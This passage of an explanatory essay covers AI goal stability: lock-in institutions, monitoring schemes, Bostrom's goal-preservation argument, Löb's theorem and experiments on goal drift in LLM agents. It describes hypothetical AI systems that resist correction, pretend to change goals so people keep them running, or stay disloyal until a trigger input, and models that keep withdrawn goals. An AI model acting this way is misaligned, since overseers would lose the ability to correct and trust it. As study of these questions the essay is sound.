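This arithmetic assumes that errors are independent. A meteor that hits a data centre destroys every copy inside it, which is why the backups have to be far apart. Distance doesn't help against a design flaw that all the copies share. If such a flaw has a 0.001 probability of making every copy wrong at once, three copies fail with a probability of about 0.0013, and a thousand copies still fail with a probability of 0.001.

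### When a computer works perfectly and the goal still changes

Error correction keeps stored data intact and makes a computer execute its program correctly. Finnveden and colleagues concede that it does not prevent changes that result from correct execution. For example, an AI system might read a persuasive book and update its weights. The update may be exactly what the program specifies, and all the backups of the new weights will match, yet the system may now pursue a different goal.

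Human goals change with hunger, age and social pressure. Developers who understood training well enough might leave those causes out of an AI system, but they can't leave out learning, because a system that learns nothing soon becomes useless. They might instead try to separate the goal from the parts of the system that learn, for example by writing it as an explicit rule for scoring outcomes. Finnveden and colleagues think this may be possible, but they point out that humans seem to hold their values as a mixture of habits, intuitions and patterns of thought, and AGI may be similar.

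Even a goal in a separate file can stop making sense. An agent's ontology is its model of what kinds of things exist and what states they can be in. If an agent replaces its ontology with a better one, the new one may lack the concepts its goal depends on. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called this an ontological crisis. He imagines an agent that has learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly separate objects. Its file still contains the original definition, but the agent can no longer use its model of the world to tell whether it is succeeding.

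The agent needs a translation. If U gives the value of each state in the old ontology, and φ matches each new state to old ones, then the value of a new state s is U(φ(s)). The hard part is choosing φ. De Blanc's proposal is to look for a pair of translations, one in each direction, that let each model imitate the other's predictions as closely as possible. He tried it on a small example:

- An agent believes that it is in a corridor with four places. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end.
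- It discovers that the corridor has five places.
- The program matches the two ends of the new corridor to the two ends of the old one. It matches the second and fourth places to the old second and third, and splits the middle place about equally between them.
- The agent therefore still values only the right end, as most people would expect.

If the programmers had instead told the agent to stand in the third of the four places, the same translation would give full value to the fourth of five places and about half value to the middle one. Nobody chose that half value; it comes from the translation method, and another reasonable method might give a different one.

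De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It covers only one class of simple models and takes too much computation for large ones. He mentions that the goal could instead be defined by what the agent's sensors report, since the sensors stay the same when the theory changes. He finds this unsatisfactory because people want the agent to change the world, and such an agent may tamper with the sensors' signal instead.

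### How the institution would check itself

*AGI and Lock-in* starts from AI systems that already share the goal of a dominant institution, an organisation with uncontested military and economic power over a whole civilisation. It argues that such an institution could build these systems because it would face an easier alignment problem than today's developers. It would need only human-level AI, could forbid more competitive but unaligned systems, and could study a system for as long as it liked before relying on it. Finnveden adds that this is not a plan for aligning AI in a realistic situation with limited time.

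The institution would store its goal as a mind, because a document records too little. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a technology invented later. An AI system could discuss thousands of borderline cases with the founders before being stored. Engineers might one day store an emulation of a founder's brain instead. When a hard case arose, the institution would start the mind from its original stored state and ask for a judgement. Such a mind could have advised Boston on what Franklin would have wanted once apprenticeships died out.

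A judge restored from storage has goals that haven't drifted, but it knows nothing about the centuries it spent there. Someone has to brief it, and Finnveden and colleagues admit that an incomplete summary can easily make a good decision sound terrible. But a complete briefing exposes the judge to whatever might have changed the goals of the systems it is supposed to check.

Finnveden and colleagues' answer is to start many copies of the AI and brief each one differently, with the evidence and arguments in a different order. Some copies can advise on how to brief the others, and the copies then compare their conclusions. If a copy's conclusion depends on which argument it heard first, the institution knows that something is wrong. This process takes time and computing power, and it can reveal a disagreement without showing which side is right. They expect it to remove much of the arbitrariness,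 though perhaps not all.

Majority votes could then eliminate drift that is effectively random. For questions with too many possible answers to vote on, a few systems would propose plans and the majority would approve those it considered safe. The institution would lose some excellent plans because most voters couldn't tell they were safe.

A more serious weakness is that AI systems tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured this on a panel of nine language models whose errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A panel of n judges with average correlation r is worth about

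n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent votes, which here is only 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The formula also implies that with this much correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than 2.6 votes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of fifteen models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, worse than the best single model at 90.5 per cent, although at least one of the fifteen had the right answer to 98.4 per cent of the questions.

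These were different models, and the institution would be using copies of one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and also between more accurate models. Giving the copies different experiences should help against drift caused by experience, but not against a weakness they all inherited from the original. If a clever but mistaken argument exploits that weakness, they may all accept it. The institution might not notice, because, as *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out, shared errors that are consistent with one another leave no contradiction to detect.

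Another remedy is to reset working systems often to a state that the institution has tested thoroughly. A system that runs for only a day has little time to drift, and testers need to examine only a day's worth of input. But each reset also erases what the system learned that day. That may not matter for a system doing a clerk's work, but it would severely impair one working as a scientist or diplomat. Finnveden and colleagues accept that constantly resetting every system is incompatible with acting competently.

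Systems that need long experience would therefore work under supervisors with less of it. A researcher might think about a problem for years while copies that had spent far less time on it approved each new idea. The supervisors couldn't judge whether every step was the best one, but they could block anything catastrophic. They would also block some correct ideas that take years to understand. Tests could also miss a disloyal system that behaved well until it saw an input it can recognise but testers can't produce, such as the factors of an enormous number. To catch such a system, the institution would need tools for reading a system's goals directly from its internal workings. Finnveden and colleagues think such tools are more likely than not to become possible eventually, if the institution chooses its systems partly for how readable they are.

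As a last resort, the institution could avoid disruptive ideas. It could train weak AI systems to recognise disruptive arguments and keep them away from other systems, stop all philosophy, or halt technological and social change. A reader doubted that any filter could catch every dangerous line of reasoning. Finnveden replied that the institution could be "unreasonably conservative" and let no system do anything resembling ethics or philosophy, but added that this seems like a bad idea. Such a ban would also be hard to combine with technological progress, because deciding how to use a new technology safely often raises ethical questions.

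This remedy sacrifices truth, since an incoherent goal could last for a million years because nobody is allowed to examine it. Stopping technology also puts survival at risk, because a civilisation that stops too early may be unable to leave Earth before the Sun makes it uninhabitable.

Several of these methods would be monstrous if used on people. The institution would erase its workers' memories, wake copies of them to answer a single question, and put them through fake crises to test their loyalty. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems might be moral patients, beings whose welfare matters for its own sake. They think it may be possible to design minds that such treatment doesn't harm, but leave the question open. They study the scheme anyway, partly because unscrupulous people might use it.

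### "Preserve democracy" in 2500

Suppose that founders in 2050 tell an institution to preserve democracy, and that by 2500 most citizens are digital minds that can copy themselves in a second. If every mind has a vote, a rich citizen can win an election by running a million copies on polling day. If copies share the vote of their original, a million beings with opinions of their own have almost no say. The founders wanted everyone to count equally and nobody to be able to buy an election, and they never had to choose between these aims.

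Whatever the institution decides, somebody can accuse it of drift. *AGI and Lock-in* offers three signs by which the institution could test the accusation.

The clearest sign that a goal has changed is a conclusion that flatly contradicts the founders' words. If a judge with 450 years of experience concludes that democracy requires a hereditary emperor, any sensible reader of those words can see that its goal has changed.

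Another sign is that a less-informed copy, on hearing a fair summary, feels certain that the experienced judge has broken a rule the copy never wanted broken. Suppose the judge abolishes elections because AI systems can predict everyone's vote perfectly. A copy from 2050 would probably object, and many people today would be glad that it did. But the same test can also flag improvements as violations. Aristotle reported that people in his time thought it democratic to choose officials by lot and oligarchic to elect them. If a stored copy of an Athenian democrat were consulted today, it would see women voting and parliaments full of elected politicians, and might well report that democracy had been overthrown. Most people now would agree with very little of that assessment. The test detects surprise, which a founder might feel either because the goal was corrupted or because it had a consequence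 the founder hadn't thought through.

The last sign is a verdict that depends on something irrelevant, such as the order in which the facts are presented. In the case of the digital voters, copies told first about the bought election might favour one vote per original, while copies told first about the silenced million might favour one vote per mind. This would suggest that the founders' goal doesn't settle the matter, but it wouldn't show that either group had drifted from that goal.

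An institution applies its goal correctly when its new judgements follow from the original goal and true facts about the new world. If its judgements change for any other reason, that is drift. The distinction is clear only where the goal determines an answer. A goal such as democracy leaves some questions open, and more of them as the world moves away from the cases its founders discussed. On those questions, the institution has to make a choice that is neither faithful nor unfaithful to the goal.

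Finnveden and colleagues would let a central interpreter make such choices, so that parts of the institution don't come into conflict over different readings. Other systems would need only to predict what the interpreter would say, aim to follow it, and ask when in doubt. Supervisors can check this more easily than whether a system fully understands democracy. But obeying the interpreter preserves only its authority, not necessarily the original goal. If each new judge sees earlier rulings, many small, defensible steps can lead to a result the founders would have hated, but if each judge starts afresh, the rulings may contradict one another. Constitutional courts have the same problem, although their judges cannot consult an original framer.

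A ban on certain weapons of mass destruction can succeed even if the institution handles borderline cases differently than its founders would have, as long as it prevents every flagrant use. The scheme is therefore much more plausible for narrow prohibitions than for ideals whose meaning people still dispute.

### How confident its supporters are

Finnveden and colleagues call their arguments about storing information and resisting outside disruption solid. They are less sure about alignment and drift. They know of no convincing objection to total stability, but they can't identify and rule out every possible source of change. They still think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to.

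They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because a completely stagnant society could achieve it. Billions or trillions of years would require space travel, and might bring alien civilisations or physical events that nobody can foresee. Leaving aliens aside, they think it is more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years. They put the probability that such stability is feasible at 20 per cent or higher.

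That figure concerns whether lock-in is feasible, not how likely it is. Finnveden agrees that competition between many powerful actors could prevent lock-in in practice. The figure is not based on a base rate, so it reflects a judgement about how good the arguments are. The most plausible kind of stability is also stagnant, which would mean giving up most of what people might want from a long future.

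### Ellen and Landry's objection

In a related argument about space travel, Carl Shulman, one of the three authors, had imagined self-replicating probes that settle the galaxy and later use its resources to create happy lives. He argued that the instructions for creating those lives might add only a billionth to the size of the software, and that comparing copies of the software would make mutations far rarer than in living things.

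Remmelt Ellen, drawing on the work of Forrest Landry, objected that such error correction can't work for AGI. A probe that can found a civilisation around an unfamiliar star has to learn, and learning rewrites its code, so comparing the code with the original no longer distinguishes damage from adaptation. Interaction with the environment also introduces errors that, in Ellen's view, nothing inside the system can detect and correct. Landry argued that every method of alignment has the same limits, because each has to compare what a system does with some reference and correct the difference, which is a kind of error correction. Landry also doubted that one small instruction could govern everything else in the probe, and compared this to one person trying to direct 100,000 people all shouting in an auditorium.

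Shulman replied that Ellen was overstating the role of error-correcting codes. He said the codes mean that "the same programs can be available and evaluate things for eons", including later changes. He agreed that they "don't cover all changes that could derive from learning", but said there were other reasons why a system's good or terrible properties might survive those changes. Ellen then asked for those reasons and argued against the codes again.

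Shulman's reply answers the complaint about comparing code. The original can run as a judge and examine what the adapted probe does, so nobody has to compare the two bit by bit. But today's models share blind spots, which is a reason to doubt that the judge would notice enough.

Feedback can miss a great deal and still work, however, as a thermostat does, if the missed errors don't build up. To show that long-run alignment must fail, Ellen and Landry would have to show not only that some errors will escape, but that the changes a judge misses tend to accumulate and push the goal in a harmful direction. Ellen offers one mechanism that could do this. If some group launches probes that mutate freely, and these multiply faster than carefully checked ones, they could take over even though every checked probe keeps its goal. This depends on rivals being able to launch such probes, which a dominant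 institution would try to prevent, and on free mutation being an advantage. Ellen leaves the second point open, asking in the notes, "does it give one though?"

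## Would an AI have reason to keep its goals?

The safeguards in *AGI and Lock-in* work from outside, with an institution that copies, tests and resets its AI systems. Those systems might also guard their goals themselves, which would help the institution if the goals were right and obstruct any correction if they were wrong. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems would do this by default. According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), he started from microeconomic theory and not from speculation about how machines think. The philosopher Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave a short version of the argument, which comes to this:

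1. An agent chooses its actions by how well they promote its present final goal, meaning whatever it pursues for its own sake.
2. If the agent later has a different final goal, it will do less for the present one.
3. The agent can foresee this and can affect whether the change happens.
4. Therefore the agent has a reason to prevent the change.

The argument doesn't depend on what the goal is, so we could use it to predict something about an AI system even if nobody knew its goals. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, used decision theory to test the idea and found that even an agent with randomly selected desires would be biased towards keeping them, provided it was good at choosing means to its ends. An agent with this bias might still change its desires, and Bostrom too claims only that an agent has *a* reason to keep its goals, one that other reasons can outweigh.

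The argument applies only to final goals. A robot whose final goal is a clean floor will readily switch from mopping to vacuuming. Bostrom thinks that, for software, keeping the final goal is even more basic than survival. A program that can copy itself loses little when one copy stops, as long as another keeps pursuing the same goal.

### When an agent would change its own goal

Bostrom allows four exceptions:

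- **Signalling.** An agent that nobody trusts may miss good bargains. It could adopt keeping its promises as a final goal and let others verify that it has done so.
- **Other people's preferences.** Others may care what the agent's goals are, and it may change them to satisfy or frustrate those people.
- **Goals about goals.** An agent may want to become the kind of agent that compassion motivates.
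- **Storage costs.** If part of a goal is expensive to store and covers a situation that will almost never arise, the agent may delete that part.

In each case the agent changes its goal because the change serves its present goal, taken as a whole. The exceptions therefore don't contradict the premises, but they could matter a lot in practice. If a system that makes paperclips expects people to switch it off for that reason, it might do better, by its own standard, to change its goal so that they leave it running. It might also just pretend to have changed if people couldn't check.

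### Does dropping a goal break any rule?

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that Bostrom's conclusion does not follow from his premises. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. Bostrom's argument relies only on means-rationality. They argue that an agent can drop a goal without violating means-rationality, because it does what the goal requires before the change and no longer has the goal afterwards.

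The objection draws on an older debate. On one reading, rationality requires only that a person's ends, beliefs and intentions fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* notes that somebody who wants an end but doesn't intend the necessary means can restore the fit by intending the means, dropping the end, or ceasing to believe that the means are necessary. It adds that these responses don't seem equally rational.

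In the online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a critic gave the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day. She knows this and doesn't press it. The critic thinks she is irrational at that moment, because she still wants a blue wall and is refusing a necessary means to it. Southan and his co-authors had anticipated this objection, and they answer that means-rationality permits people to set themselves up to fail at a goal they will no longer have when they fail. The critic replies that neglecting the means is irrational no matter when the failure occurs.

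Whether an AI has reason to keep its goals depends largely on how it scores the future. Suppose a machine will make ten paperclips today whatever it does. It can then either keep making ten a day for nine more days, or change its goal and make thirty cakes a day instead.

| What the agent counts | Keeps its goal | Changes its goal | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips made today | 10 | 10 | Neither |
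| Paperclips made over all ten days | 100 | 10 | Keeping |
| Whatever it wants on each day | 100 | 280 | Changing |
| Failures to make paperclips on days when it wants them | 0 | 0 | Neither |

Only the agent in the second row has Bostrom's reason to keep its goal. The last row is closest to what Southan means, since he says that dropping a goal "does not dissatisfy anything". The critic's reply works for Marian because she wants the wall to be blue, and the wall can be blue whether or not she still cares. The reply would not work if she wanted only to avoid frustrated wishes.

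The timing objection therefore shows that rationality alone doesn't put an agent in the second row. Southan grants that keeping a goal usually helps achieve it, and he doesn't predict that AI systems will abandon theirs. He also finds it plausible that developers will build systems that belong in the second row. One commenter expects this because people are roughly like that, and because nobody has a good plan for building a very useful system that isn't. This argument is weaker than Omohundro's because it depends on how developers are likely to build AI, not on what any rational agent must do. It is also easier to test, for instance with the experiments in which current models appear to protect their preferences.

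### Could a better understanding change a final goal?

Totschnig (2019), in *Fully autonomous AI*, objects to how the first premise describes a goal. He calls an agent fully autonomous only if it can choose its own goal, and argues that an AI with a general understanding of the world and of itself may come to change its final goal. As the computer scientist Dennis (2020) summarises his reasoning in a published reply, *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a system must interpret even a goal as simple as maximising paperclips before it can pursue it. Totschnig finds it hard to believe that a superintelligence would stick for ever to one rigid idea of a paperclip and never ask what paperclips are for. Once it asks, its values guide the answer, and it may revise the goal to fit them.

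Dennis also finds it hard to imagine a superintelligence this rigid, but doubts that this "failure of imagination" proves that none could exist. She describes a system that makes paperclips because its highest goal is to serve humanity, and that switches to making something else when the world has enough of them. It would look very flexible, but its highest goal would not have changed. Anyone who claims that a system's final goal has changed therefore has to show that the old goal wasn't serving a deeper one.

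Bostrom could also answer with his orthogonality thesis, which says that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A system that learns what a paperclip is for gains a new belief, but on David Hume's theory of motivation, a belief moves nobody to act without some desire. Bostrom thinks his thesis could hold even if Hume were wrong and some moral truths did motivate everyone who fully understood them, because a system could be superb at planning and still lack the ability to understand those truths. A post on The Ethics Blog (2022) suggests that Totschnig may be projecting onto AI a human self-image, that of a person who reconsiders life's aims on learning something new.

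People do seem to change their final goals, though. Bostrom gives the example of someone who cares little for children in general but decides to have one, expecting to love the child for its own sake later. He suggests several explanations that are consistent with the argument, such as that the person already wanted to become someone who cares in that way. He also thinks people often let their goals drift because they don't know precisely what those goals are.

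That last point helps Totschnig more than Bostrom allows, because a system trained on examples may not have precise goals either. *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* argues that training forms values for the situations met in training. When a system enters a new domain, its existing values can favour adding a new value that covers the domain and disturbs the old ones as little as possible. The system then has reason to protect its goals where they already apply and to extend them where they don't. Many small extensions could take the system far from where it began, as a series of rulings can take an institution's interpreter far from the starting point.

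### Agents with many goals

Bostrom's first premise also assumes that the agent has something like a single goal. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that no intelligent agent produced by evolution is like this. Natural selection gave animals many partly independent mechanisms, such as taste, pain, fear and curiosity, each of which rules out some kinds of bad action before they do harm. Nothing combines the outputs of these mechanisms into one score. A hungry person eats freely, then remembers wanting to lose weight once less hungry. An animal approaching something may hear a twig crack, become afraid and flee. Heylighen thinks this inconsistency makes agents adaptable, and that an obsession with one goal would make an AI less intelligent.

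He adds that no agent could carry out a plan as broad as removing every obstacle to its goal. It might replace wood with metal because of termites, then replace the metal with concrete because of rust, and then find that concrete decays too. The number of possibilities soon exceeds what any computer could examine.

This argument is a stronger objection to perfect planning than to protecting a goal. An agent can notice that someone plans to retrain it without knowing every obstacle it might face. A person with many values can also still want to keep them. Parents have many conflicting wishes, yet nearly all would refuse a pill that made them stop caring about their children.

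It is less certain that an AI would have reason to keep its goals if it has many of them. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that self-preservation may serve one of an agent's goals but need not serve the whole set. The same is true of keeping a goal. Suppose an assistant values both honesty and pleasing its users. Its desire to please sometimes gets in the way of honesty, so if it considered only honesty, it would have reason to remove that desire. If the assistant gives each value a fixed weight and maximises the total, it will still want to keep both. But if the situation determines which value prevails, it might accept a change in one conversation that it would refuse in the next, and someone could then alter its goals by asking at the right moment.

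Heylighen also says that language models have only the goals that users give them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face fit this description because another agent supplied their goal. But a goal that comes from outside can give a system the same reason to avoid interference until the task is done, if the system scores the future as shown in the second row of the table.

### Wanting to keep a goal and being able to

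An agent with a reason to keep its goal may still fail to keep it. Dennis notes that the usual argument assumes an agent with a perfect model of the world, which no agent can have because the model would have to be as complex as the world itself. An agent may therefore change its goal by accident, even if it would never choose an action it believed would do so. It may also settle for the first plan that seems good enough without examining how that plan would affect its goals.

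Southan observes that an AI system may also keep its goal only because nobody has given it a way to change it, in which case its own reasons play no part. A thermostat keeps its setting this way. Anyone forecasting whether a system's goals will persist therefore has to ask both what the system would prefer and who controls its weights. For present models, the developer controls them.

### Löb's theorem and trust in successors

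An agent that did control its own redesign would have to decide which successors to trust. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), for an agent that acts only on proofs. The obstacle comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let T be a formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and let φ be any statement in it. The theorem is:

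If T proves "if φ is provable in T, then φ is true", then T proves φ.

Löb showed that a system T can prove "if φ is provable in T, then φ" only when it also proves φ, even though the statement seems harmless. His proof uses Kurt Gödel's methods to construct a statement ψ that is equivalent to "if ψ is provable in T, then φ".

1. If T proves ψ, it also proves that ψ is provable, and from these two it proves φ. T can follow this reasoning itself, so T proves "if ψ is provable, then φ is provable".
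2. By assumption, T proves "if φ is provable, then φ". Joining the two, T proves "if ψ is provable, then φ".
3. That is equivalent to ψ, so T proves ψ, and it also proves that ψ is provable.
4. From steps 2 and 3, T proves φ.

Now suppose an agent takes an action only after proving in T that the action will achieve its goal. It considers building a cleverer successor that follows the same rule and also uses T. The agent knows the successor will take an action only if T proves that the action achieves the goal. To conclude that the action will achieve it, the agent needs the principle that what T proves about such actions is true. But the agent also reasons in T, so by Löb's theorem it can establish this principle for a particular action only if it can prove that the action achieves the goal. It would therefore have to check each of the successor's actions beforehand, which building a cleverer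 successor was meant to avoid.

The agent can trust a successor that uses a weaker system, because its own system, T, may include an axiom that everything the weaker system proves is true. That successor can then trust only something weaker still. A line of agents that began with a hundred such axioms and gave one up at every handover would have none left after a hundred generations. The same obstacle applies to an agent's trust in its future self. A successor that the agent can't prove trustworthy may still be trustworthy.

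Relaxing the rule carelessly creates the opposite problem. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, in *Problems of Self-Reference in Self-Improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2014), describe an agent that must ensure somebody eventually presses a button. If it can prove that its successor will ensure this, it doesn't need to press the button today. Every successor can reason the same way, so nobody ever presses it.

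Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper describes a method Fallenstein found that partly avoids both problems. Every generation uses the same axioms, which contain an unspecified number κ. Each agent can show that its successor's theorems hold when κ is reduced by one. The axioms no longer get weaker, but the guarantee weakens by one step at each handover, which prevents an endless series of agents from relying on one another.

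This solved the problem for some simple agents in formal logic. In *Vingean Reflection* (2015), Fallenstein and Soares accepted that real agents are unlikely to base all their behaviour on proofs, but defended the work as the best available model of how an agent might reason about a successor whose individual choices it can't predict. An agent that acts on probabilities can rely on a successor it is 99 per cent sure of, as people rely on a surgeon. It then has to decide how much risk to accept, which Löb's theorem doesn't address.

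### Letting goals change at a regulated rate

In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, Goertzel (2024) doubts that anyone can hold an advanced system's goals fixed by force. A system with some unchangeable parts will often adapt its other parts to work around them, and it could persuade or bribe people to change the "unchangeable" ones. He proposes giving the system a metagoal, a goal about how its other goals may change. One kind of metagoal aims to keep goals stable, while another aims at "moderated goal evolution", which lets top-level goals change only gradually.

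For stability, he relies mainly on the contraction mapping theorem. Let F be the rule that turns one version of a system into the next, and let d measure the distance between two versions. If there is a number c below 1 such that

d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ c × d(x, y)

for all x and y, then repeated use of F leads to one fixed point, which F leaves unchanged. Goertzel applies this to probability distributions over a system's possible states, but a single number is enough to show how it works. Suppose a system gives privacy a weight of 0.2, and each revision halves the old weight and adds 0.3. The weight goes from 0.2 to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.55, and settles at 0.6.

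The system's goals are then stable, but the weight has settled at 0.6, three times its original value. A system that started at 0.9 would also end at 0.6, because under this theorem the starting weight doesn't affect the final one. Designers who want to preserve a particular goal would have to choose a revision rule whose fixed point is that goal, so they would still have to specify the goal precisely.

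Moderated evolution has a different weakness, because it limits how fast goals change but not how far they can eventually move. If the weight on an original aim can fall by up to 2 per cent a year, it can fall by as much as 64 per cent in fifty years and 98 per cent in two hundred. The limit does give people time to notice a bad trend and step in, so it suits feedback control much better than it suits a founder who wants permanence.

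Goertzel would combine the two, letting goals evolve when this seems manageable and keeping them fixed when too much is uncertain. He describes his mathematics as only semi-formal and doesn't expect a full general solution. Bostrom's argument also applies to the metagoal, because a system that cares about its metagoal has a reason to protect it. Goertzel's more elaborate versions let the metagoal evolve gradually too. They even let the measure of what counts as gradual evolve, which makes a limit on the pace of change hard to enforce.

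### A large gain in ability at a small risk

Imagine an agent that can accept an upgrade. The upgrade would multiply what the agent can achieve by k, but with probability p it would also replace the agent's goal with an unrelated one. If the agent expects to achieve 1 unit of its goal without the upgrade, and nothing if its goal changes, it should accept when

(1 − p) × k > 1

For a tenfold gain, this holds for any risk below 90 per cent. If the changed agent would use its new powers to undo ten units' worth of the old goal, the limit falls to 45 per cent. An agent that cares only about its present goal, as Bostrom's first premise requires, would therefore be quite willing to risk that goal. Bostrom lists cognitive enhancement among the things most agents have reason to seek.

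This matters much more when the agent is offered upgrades repeatedly. Suppose each upgrade doubles the agent's ability and carries a 5 per cent risk to its goal. Accepting is right every time, since 0.95 × 2 is 1.9, which is greater than 1. After fifty upgrades, the chance that the original goal has survived is about 8 per cent. The agent has most probably lost its goal, even though it had a good reason to keep it and followed its reasons correctly at every step.

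An agent that acted only on proofs would refuse the first upgrade, even if the risk were one in a million, and might soon fall behind less careful rivals. A more practical agent would try to lower the risk, perhaps by waiting until it understood the upgrade better or by leaving an unmodified copy of itself in charge of the upgraded one.

Whether an upgrade is worth the risk also depends on the goal. The doubling assumes that twice the ability is worth twice as much, as it might be to an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible. An agent that only wants to keep an archive safe, and already has a 98 per cent chance of success, gains little from more ability. If an upgrade would raise that chance to 99 per cent, the agent should refuse it whenever the risk to its goal exceeds about 1 per cent. A system is therefore more likely to keep a modest goal that it is already almost sure to achieve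 than an ambitious one.

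## How far the goals of present AI systems drift

Whatever reasons an AI system may have for keeping its goals, experiments can show whether it does. Researchers currently measure three things:

- how closely an agent keeps to a goal in its instructions during one long task
- whether a disposition from training survives further training
- whether a disposition passes to another model that learns from the first model's output

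### Running a fund under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. They gave each agent a goal in its instructions, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each simulated quarter, the agent looked at new share prices and bought or sold shares. Some stocks suited its goal, while others suited the rival goal of maximising profit. Over 30 quarters the agent also read emails from dissatisfied investors and news about more successful competitors, but none of these messages contained an explicit instruction to change its goal.

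The drift score is the share of its budget that an agent put into suitable stocks without this pressure, minus the share it put into them under pressure. An agent that invested 80 per cent without pressure and 60 per cent under it scored 0.2. The worst possible score is 1. Arike and colleagues ran every test 20 times and counted a run as zero if the agent did better under pressure. This makes very small scores hard to interpret. An agent that did 0.1 worse in half its runs and 0.1 better in the other half would average 0.05, even though pressure made no difference overall.

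All four models drifted when the instructions only stated the goal. Agents told to minimise emissions had drift scores between 0.25 and 0.37, and agents told to maximise profit scored between 0.51 and 0.93. Adding that this was the agent's "one and only goal", and that it should ignore the other, significantly reduced drift in every case. In the profit version, the more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted furthest under the plain instructions, scoring above 0.9, while Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini scored between 0.5 and 0.6. The more capable models also responded more strongly to the firmer wording. The test with plain instructions therefore probably measured both how each model interpreted a loosely worded instruction and how well it could keep to a clear one.

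A harder test required the agents to change course by themselves. The instructions told them to pursue profit first, as a means to their goal of cutting emissions, and to return to that goal once the fund reached a certain size. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet mostly kept to the goal even after 64 quarters, a record of more than 90,000 tokens (word fragments), about as long as a novel. In 240 runs, its purchases never drifted from the goal, and at worst it kept a small amount of high-emission stock that it should have sold. The other models, too, were worse at selling unsuitable stocks than at avoiding new ones.

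Completing 240 runs without a failure gives only limited assurance over long periods. Even if the runs were independent and equally difficult, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1.2 per cent a run, at 95 per cent confidence. An agent that failed at that rate and did one such task a day would more likely than not fail at least once within two months.

Arike and colleagues also looked for the cause of drift, and they conclude that agents drift mainly by imitating their own past behaviour. They call the evidence for this only suggestive, and most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant. One test examined whether instructions lose their influence as more text separates them from the agent's next decision. When a single message of the same length that repeated one token replaced the profit phase, most of the drift went away, which suggests that length alone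 was not the main cause. In another test, they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's own replies and actions with random strings. The more random strings an agent's record contained, the more it drifted, apparently because it continued the pattern.

### Taking over from an agent that drifted

If agents imitate the record in front of them, a reliable agent might go wrong by taking over an unreliable one's work. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Inherited Goal Drift*, using the same simulation with newer models. They scored each quarter separately, so an agent could recover after a bad one. An agent scored 0 if all its money was in suitable stocks and 1 if all was in unsuitable ones.

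All the newer models showed almost no drift over 30 quarters when they ran the fund from the start with the goal of maximising profit. Menon and colleagues then gave each model the record of a 30-quarter run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and had it manage the fund for ten more quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted even further. The versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason at length before acting usually identified the right goal but did not fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to it fully. When the record included 32 quarters spent on a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 reliably recovered.

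Clearer instructions helped here as well. GPT-5 mini recovered reliably only when it was told that the budget it had to invest included the stocks it already held. In the longer test, most models put new money into the right stocks but left the old money where it was. Some of this drift may therefore reflect uncertainty about how much of a predecessor's work to undo.

The first takeover test used a single drifted record and ten runs per model, so it can't show how common the problem is. The results also depended on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, Menon and colleagues told agents to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, and measured drift by counting patients in the wrong order. Critically ill patients had a 20 per cent chance of dying at each step, and patient deaths and messages from administrators put pressure on the agents to treat the sickest first. Most models resisted,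 and only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably after taking over from a drifted GPT-4o mini. Because drift scores measure obedience to instructions, even bad ones, the best-scoring agents were those that kept sorting patients by insurance while simulated people died.

An agent can also keep a goal that its operators have withdrawn. Menon and colleagues had agents pursue profit for 15 quarters, then rewrote the instructions to require low emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched reliably. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal, although the version of Sonnet that reasons at length usually switched. Imitating the record can explain both this failure and the one in the takeover test, where it led agents away from the assigned goal.

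Finnveden and colleagues suggest resetting an agent to its stored state, which would remove such a record. But the record comes back if the new copy has to read its predecessor's files to do its job.

### When instructions conflict with training

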